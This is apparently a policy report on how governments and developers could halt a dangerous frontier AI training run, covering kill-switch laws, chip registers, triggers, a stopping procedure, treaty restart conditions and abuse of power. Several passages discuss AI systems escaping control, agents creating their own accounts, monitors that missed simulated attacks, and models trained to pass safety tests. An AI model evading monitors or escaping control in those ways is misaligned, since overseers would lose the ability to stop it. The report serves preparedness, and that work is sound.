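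The other side of the calculation is the risk to everyone. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and the same halt lowered its chance by one in 100,000, the halt would save 80,000 lives on average. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios. Someone who agrees with him will expect a useful halt to reduce the risk by much more than one in 100,000, while someone who thinks the halt would only put a less careful developer in the lead will expect more deaths on both sides of the calculation.

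A halt would probably cause fewer deaths from delayed treatments than the simple calculation implies, because researchers could keep using existing models and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. The number grows with the length of the halt, though, and reaches 600,000 a year if a cure does depend on the next model. Patients have no say when a company or a group of companies decides to stop. If a country makes the halt mandatory, its patients can at least vote for the legislators who write the law, but patients in other countries cannot.

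## What must be ready before a halt is needed?

Engineers can stop a training run within minutes, but an official may need days to find out whom to call, which chips the run is using and what the law allows. When officials learn of a dangerous run, they have only the contacts, records and powers that already exist.

### What could stop a run in a day, a month or a year?

| Time available | What could stop training | What must exist beforehand | Has any government prepared it? |
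|---|---|---|---|
| A day | A request to the company, or an order from an official or judge | A named decision-maker, contacts who answer at any hour, and a clear legal power | Partly: China has a national emergency plan that includes AI, and California has proposed a shutdown power |
| A month | Emergency orders, suspension by cloud providers, an agreement among companies | Draft orders, suitable cloud contracts, an agreement that competition officials have already reviewed | Partly: Britain has a general emergency law, and the US has a procedure for approving company agreements |
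| A year or more | Legislation, inspections, a treaty | A chip register, trained inspectors, tested ways to check compliance, regular talks between governments | Partly: the US and China have set up a dialogue but have not agreed to inspections |

A request is the fastest option and takes almost no preparation. Each developer would name a person who can stop a run at any hour, and the government would name the official who makes the call. Both would need deputies. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that the organisation with technical control may not be the one that developed the model, so the list of contacts should also include cloud providers and data centre operators.

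If the company refuses, the official needs the power to compel it. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had an effect within hours, but it relied on export controls, which do not stop training inside the US.

With a month, officials could issue a fuller order and defend it in court. A cloud provider could suspend a developer without risking a lawsuit if its contracts already allowed it to do so when notified by the government. Companies could not negotiate a joint halt from scratch in that time, since even the pandemic supply agreement of 2020 took about three months.

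Laws and treaties take much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect more than four years later. A government that waits for clear proof of danger before negotiating will have to rely on faster but weaker measures in the meantime.

### Which preparations become harder with time?

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

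| How hard to reverse? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the US and China |
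| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Current trends are the main evidence that the window is closing. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smugglers move others without records. Frontier developers and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train a model across separate sites. Companies are also racing to automate AI research, which could produce dangerous models directly and make limits on human researchers much less useful.

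These trends show the direction but not how much time remains. The paper cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the highest rate, the computation needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below a 10^24 FLOP limit in less than 14 months, instead of the roughly four years calculated earlier. The paper concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and argues for acting early because governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

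Officials who stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model have to watch a few large sites, while those who act afterwards may have to watch thousands of small ones. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and no developer can yet prove to a rival government that it has deleted them all.

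The paper recommends that governments make five preparations, which it does not rank. The first it lists is to find and track existing chips and require new ones to report their location in order to work. The others are to keep chip production limited to a few producers, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and pursue diplomacy, especially between the US and China.

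Tracking chips is a sensible place to start, because every later inspection depends on knowing where they are. But it would do little in an emergency next month. Officials would already know the largest sites and would mainly need to learn quickly what a developer had found, so reporting rules are more urgent for that purpose. The paper calls the present cost of its measures relatively small but gives no estimate. A concentrated chip industry also has drawbacks, including high prices and dependence on Taiwan.

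### Which governments have a plan?

China has the most developed written plans for an AI emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. National guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a response in four phases, which in Chinese emergency law are prevention, warning, response and recovery. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

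An incident plan may not cover a model that is still in training and has harmed nobody. Companies' safety frameworks could fill that gap by defining danger levels in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese rules with the EU's code of practice and American state laws, and finds that governments are converging on the use of such frameworks.

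Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the country's general crisis arrangements. The Strategist warns that officials may treat an AI emergency as an ordinary cyberattack and call in the wrong people. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls in September 2026 for an AI "kill switch", a mechanism for shutting down a dangerous system.

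California is preparing a kill switch for frontier models. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked for advice on one that independent organisations would keep testing. Two months later, his office published recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that would require independent testing at every stage of training and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

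These are still proposals, although Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving the independent organisations. If legislators acted at once, California would have the power to order a shutdown some months before it had approved any organisation to test the shutdown mechanism.

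The federal government has mostly prepared to share information. Trump's June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and a voluntary review of new models, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two exercises with AI companies, and in January 2025 it published a playbook based on them. The participants gained useful practice in responding to cyberattacks involving AI systems, but stopping a training run would require different people and powers.

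The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommended that officials write contingency plans for AI emergencies and make CAISI, the federal testing centre, the lead agency. A bill in the House of Representatives would instead create an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

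The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, about three times the daily cost of renting the example cluster at October's H100 price. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

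### What should a halt plan contain?

Officials need a register of large data centres that records where they are, who owns the chips, who rents them and who can switch them off. For each large training run, the register should also give the planned computation, the computation used so far and the expected finishing date. If a halt were needed, officials could then see on the first day how long they had before each run finished.

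**Triggers.** RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as losing control of an AI system and how to detect it. American stock exchanges have a precise trigger that doesn't require anyone to decide whether the danger is real. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. No single number measures the danger of an AI model, so a plan would need several triggers, such as a failed test, an escape from a test environment or the theft of the model's weights.

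Automated monitoring cannot be the only source of alarms. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports that OpenAI believes its new monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But when Anthropic tried 40 simulated attacks on its own monitoring, 20 escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. If each trial had a 50% chance of detecting an attack, about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The monitor evidently misses some attacks consistently, so checking again with the same monitor helps little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause, which would let the people closest to a run act on what a monitor misses.

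Government lawyers can draft most of a halt order in advance, leaving blanks for the training run, the evidence and the end date. One version would address the developer, and others would address the cloud provider and the data centre operator in case the developer refused.

An order to cut the electricity should come last. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power fast enough to stop a system that had escaped its operator's control. Backup generators would also keep many sites running, as they did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. They considered finished models, which can run at small sites that are hard to find. A large training run is easier to locate, but its data centre may also have backup power.

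A halt should normally leave existing models available to customers and let researchers study the model that caused the alarm in a secure environment. A limit on chips would make this exemption hard to abuse. With 5% of the example cluster, researchers would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

**A stopping procedure.** The safest order of steps depends on the danger, but a basic version could be:

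1. Cut the model's internal agents off from the internet and cancel their passwords and access keys. Staff should also look for accounts the agents created themselves.
2. Save the run, including the weights, the settings needed to resume it and the activity records, then stop the training program.
3. Find every saved version and derived model, move them to locked storage and require two people to approve any access.
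4. Move hospitals, utilities and other essential users of an affected model to an older version or a backup system.
5. Have an outside evaluator confirm from job records that the run has stopped.

Saving the run preserves a possibly dangerous model that someone could steal. But deleting it would destroy evidence of what went wrong and make a false alarm far more expensive. Partly for this reason, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights, but it would need a stricter rule on who may access them.

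Customers also need plans. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations that depend on AI to prepare for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world. A halt to training alone would not disrupt most of them, but some may already be using the model under investigation.

RAND recommends that developers practice regularly for emergencies. American nuclear plants must hold a full exercise with state and local officials every two years. A developer could go further and stop a real run without warning its engineers. Stopping the example cluster for an hour would cost about $274,000 in idle chips. The developer would learn whether the contacts answer, whether the saved run can resume and whether anyone has forgotten a copy.

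### A dangerous test result on Monday morning

Suppose a developer is 70% of the way through a 10^26 FLOP run on the example cluster. At 9 a.m. on Monday, staff test the latest saved version, and it breaks into a simulated power company without help. If nobody intervenes, the run will finish early on Wednesday of the following week.

**If the company acts alone,** its most important choice is whether to stop the run before repeating the test or keep training until it is sure, and it must decide before lunch. Stopping costs about $6.6 million a day in idle chips. If it keeps training until the board meets on Thursday, the run will complete about a third of its remaining work, and the model may become more capable.

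Suppose the company stops on Monday and a second test on Tuesday confirms the result. On Wednesday staff look for copies of the model and for older models with the same ability. By Friday the company has to decide whether to tell the public, its rivals and the government. California's 15-day reporting rule would probably not apply, because a test result with no harm or loss of control is not an incident under that law. The following Monday, managers review the new safeguards and decide for themselves whether to resume.

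If the companies have an agreement, the developer stops training on Monday and alerts their shared auditor, who repeats the test on Tuesday. On Wednesday the auditor tells the other companies what the model can do, leaving out details that would help someone build a cyberweapon. One rival insists that its model is too different for the agreement to cover. If it keeps training while it argues until Friday, on a cluster identical to the developer's, it completes another 7 × 10^24 FLOP after receiving the warning. A better agreement would require every company to stop training for 72 hours when it receives a warning and to argue about similarity during the pause.

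The companies had no such agreement in December 2026. Their lawyers would probably tell each company to decide alone, and perhaps only the first developer would have stopped by the end of the week. American officials could warn Beijing through the new incident channel, but China would have no duty to stop its own developers and would want to see the evidence first. The two governments might be able to arrange a meeting of experts within a week.

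**If the government has a law for halts,** with terms similar to the 14-day order and five-day review discussed earlier, the developer calls the duty official on Monday morning. Evaluators already working at the company confirm the result by evening, and the official signs a prepared order. Engineers stop the run that night. On Tuesday the evaluators check the job records, and on Wednesday the developer asks the review panel to lift the order. The panel rules by Saturday. If it upholds the order, the order lapses unless officials show within nine more days that the danger probably remains.

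Without such a law, American officials would first ask the developer to halt the run. If it refused, California's attorney general could seek a temporary restraining order on Tuesday, using the company's own test as evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help as drafted, because it excludes incidents in structured testing, does not mention training and applies only to systems that a company makes available to others. Officials could widen the definition of a covered system by regulation, but the exclusion for tests would remain.

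Officials have an easier case when a developer reports its own result. If an employee reported it and managers denied it, officials might spend two days obtaining the records, and the run would continue in the meantime unless the law let them stop it before they had the evidence.

### When should training restart?

A plan must also specify how a halt ends. Finke (2026) examined this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* for a treaty that limits the computation used in a training run. Its members could end the halt gradually by raising the limit in steps. Finke rates possible conditions for raising the limit by how well they track the real danger (accuracy), how easily everyone can tell that they are met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave each state (sovereignty) and how well similar conditions have worked before (precedent).

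| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No stated condition, so all members must agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

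A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers can prepare for the date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, a developer could get 243 times as much out of the same chips by the end of a five-year halt. This is the overhang problem again, and limits on research would reduce it.

A safety test tracks the danger more closely, if anyone can design a good one. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A halt that depended on the smaller test would have ended too soon. Companies would also train their models to pass whatever test the treaty named. An absence of incidents is even weaker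 evidence, because existing models may behave well while the next one does not. A country that wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Political decisions can take account of things no test measures, such as a rival's secret project or mass unemployment, but they also let a government act for its own advantage. If every member has to agree to a restart, a country that is behind can prolong the halt for as long as it likes. One impatient government can end the halt for everyone if members are free to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' warships, ended two years after Japan gave notice in December 1934.

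Finke recommends a mixture, in which the treaty would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for continuing AI development safely. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

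This design makes an endless halt unlikely but does much less to prevent one that ends too soon. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and restart after five years. If the treaty instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, the same government might never sign. Raising the limit in small steps reduces the stakes of each decision, though lowering the limit again can't undo a step that produces a dangerous model.

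Officials who halt a single domestic run have an easier task, because they can name the fault that caused the halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that developers make an affirmative safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that continuing is safe, before moving to the next stage. A halt order could expire on a fixed date unless officials prove that danger remains. A longer halt could require the developer to make its case and the regulator to answer by a deadline. If the regulator misses the deadline, someone else should review the case, because automatic approval may end the halt too soon and automatic refusal may prolong it indefinitely.

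### Could a government abuse the power to stop training?

The power to stop a company's most valuable project within hours would also let a government punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 gives grounds for this concern, since officials used one legal threat after another to try to change how the company supplied its models. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who may use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use is justified.

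Emergency powers also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. An AI emergency that lasted as long as the president wished could become a permanent licensing system without a vote in Congress.

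The AI Kill Switch Act contains some safeguards. The homeland security secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, keep the order proportionate to the incident and report to Congress. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to obey in the meantime, and its request to the secretary would fail if it went unanswered for five days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no deadline for the court. An automatic expiry and a fast ruling by an independent panel would fix both faults.

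Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive measure that stops the danger, and check afterwards that it worked. A law could require officials to explain their choice of measure in the written order. It could also make them apply the same published triggers to every developer and explain any decision not to act, because a government can also abuse the power by sparing a favoured company.

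The technical design of a halt mechanism also affects how easily it could be misused. Scribner describes a CNAS proposal for chips that stop working without a valid licence. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down any developer in the country, and so could a hacker who stole the licensing keys. If a company's own engineers had to carry out the order, the halt would be slower and easier to resist, but several people could notice if the order was unlawful or forged.
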